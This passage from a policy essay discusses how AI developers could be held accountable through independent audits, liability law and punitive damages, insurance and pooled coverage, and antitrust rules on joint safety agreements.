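The proposal by Brundage and colleagues deals less fully with auditors' financial conflicts of interest. A company that chooses and pays its auditor can look for a lenient one, much as banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities. The proposal would require standard contracts, disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. It would also create a body to oversee auditors, with the power to withdraw their accreditation, and it calls for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

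Even a good audit may cover less than the public assumes. KPMG gave SVB's parent company a clean audit opinion on 24 February 2023, two weeks before the bank failed. The opinion covered the company's accounts, not whether depositors were about to leave. The outside review of Anthropic is similarly limited to whether the company follows its own procedures. Auditors could say publicly that a developer's policy allowed too much risk, but someone else would have to stop a model's release.

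### Liability and insurance

Liability law could give developers a financial reason to listen to auditors. A company that has to pay for the harm it causes gains from preventing it, without anyone having to write detailed rules. This works reasonably well for damage the company can afford. For anything larger, the company can lose no more than its own value, as in the earlier example of a $500 billion firm that causes $10 trillion of harm.

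As a partial solution, the law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes. Suppose a type of failure causes 1,000 small accidents for every $1 trillion disaster. The $500 billion firm could pay only half the cost of the disaster. If courts added $500 million to the damages for each small accident, the firm would on average pay the other half, and would have to start paying long before the disaster.

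A court would need to know the ratio of accidents to disasters, though. If it were 100 to one, the right addition would be $5 billion. At 10,000 to one, it would be $50 million. Some catastrophes may also happen without smaller accidents first. The proposal is probably most useful for AI agents, which already cause minor incidents, and least useful for an engineered epidemic.

Insurance can add money and scrutiny. An insurer that expects to pay for accidents may inspect its customer and charge less if the safeguards are good. But the insurer's loss is capped too, so one that covers the first $1 billion has no financial reason to care whether the damage is $2 billion or $2 trillion. Ziosi and colleagues leave risk transfer out of their account of risk mitigation because it does not itself reduce harm. Paying for damage does not reduce it, although an insurer's inspections might.

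Insurers may also refuse to cover AI at all. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from their policies, and to require developers that sell to the government to have explicit AI cover. Outsiders would learn something from a refusal, since an insurer that has seen a developer's safeguards and still won't sell cover probably thinks the risk is too large or too uncertain to price.

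American nuclear operators pool the cost of large accidents. Each reactor site carries about $500 million of private insurance, and if an accident costs more than that, all the operators must contribute, up to a total of roughly $16 billion. Like the FDIC's levy, this makes firms pay for one another's failures. A similar pool would give AI developers a reason to care about their competitors' safety, but even $16 billion would cover less than 1% of a $10 trillion catastrophe.

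### Antitrust and joint limits

If developers cared about one another's safety, they might try to agree on common limits. In the earlier two-firm example, each firm should buy an expensive safeguard only if the other does, so an agreement would benefit everyone. But American antitrust law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict competition, and a promise to delay better products could look like one.

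Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Sam Altman of OpenAI said safety work need not wait for one. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*).

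The subscribers will have to show that there was an agreement, because executives can each say that a slowdown would be wise without having agreed to anything. A company that delays a product on its own normally doesn't break antitrust law. Agreeing with competitors to delay would be much riskier legally, even with a good motive. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. Sharing a test method or a warning about a new attack is much safer than agreeing on a release date, because it doesn't limit what customers can buy.

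The US Chamber of Commerce questioned antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), and most of those who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their caution is understandable, since large developers could use a safety agreement to hold back smaller rivals. Guidance would probably be enough to let developers exchange technical information. It would give a joint pause less protection, because customers could still sue even if the Justice Department promised not to.

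A narrow waiver would have a precedent. In 2020 the US government used the Defense Production Act to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic, with some protection from antitrust suits. However, the suppliers were coordinating to get more goods to people who needed them, while AI developers would be agreeing to withhold some of their products. Banks seldom need such agreements about capital, because their supervisors set the minimum for all of them. If a government set limits for AI developers in the same way, they could all follow the limits without an agreement among themselves.
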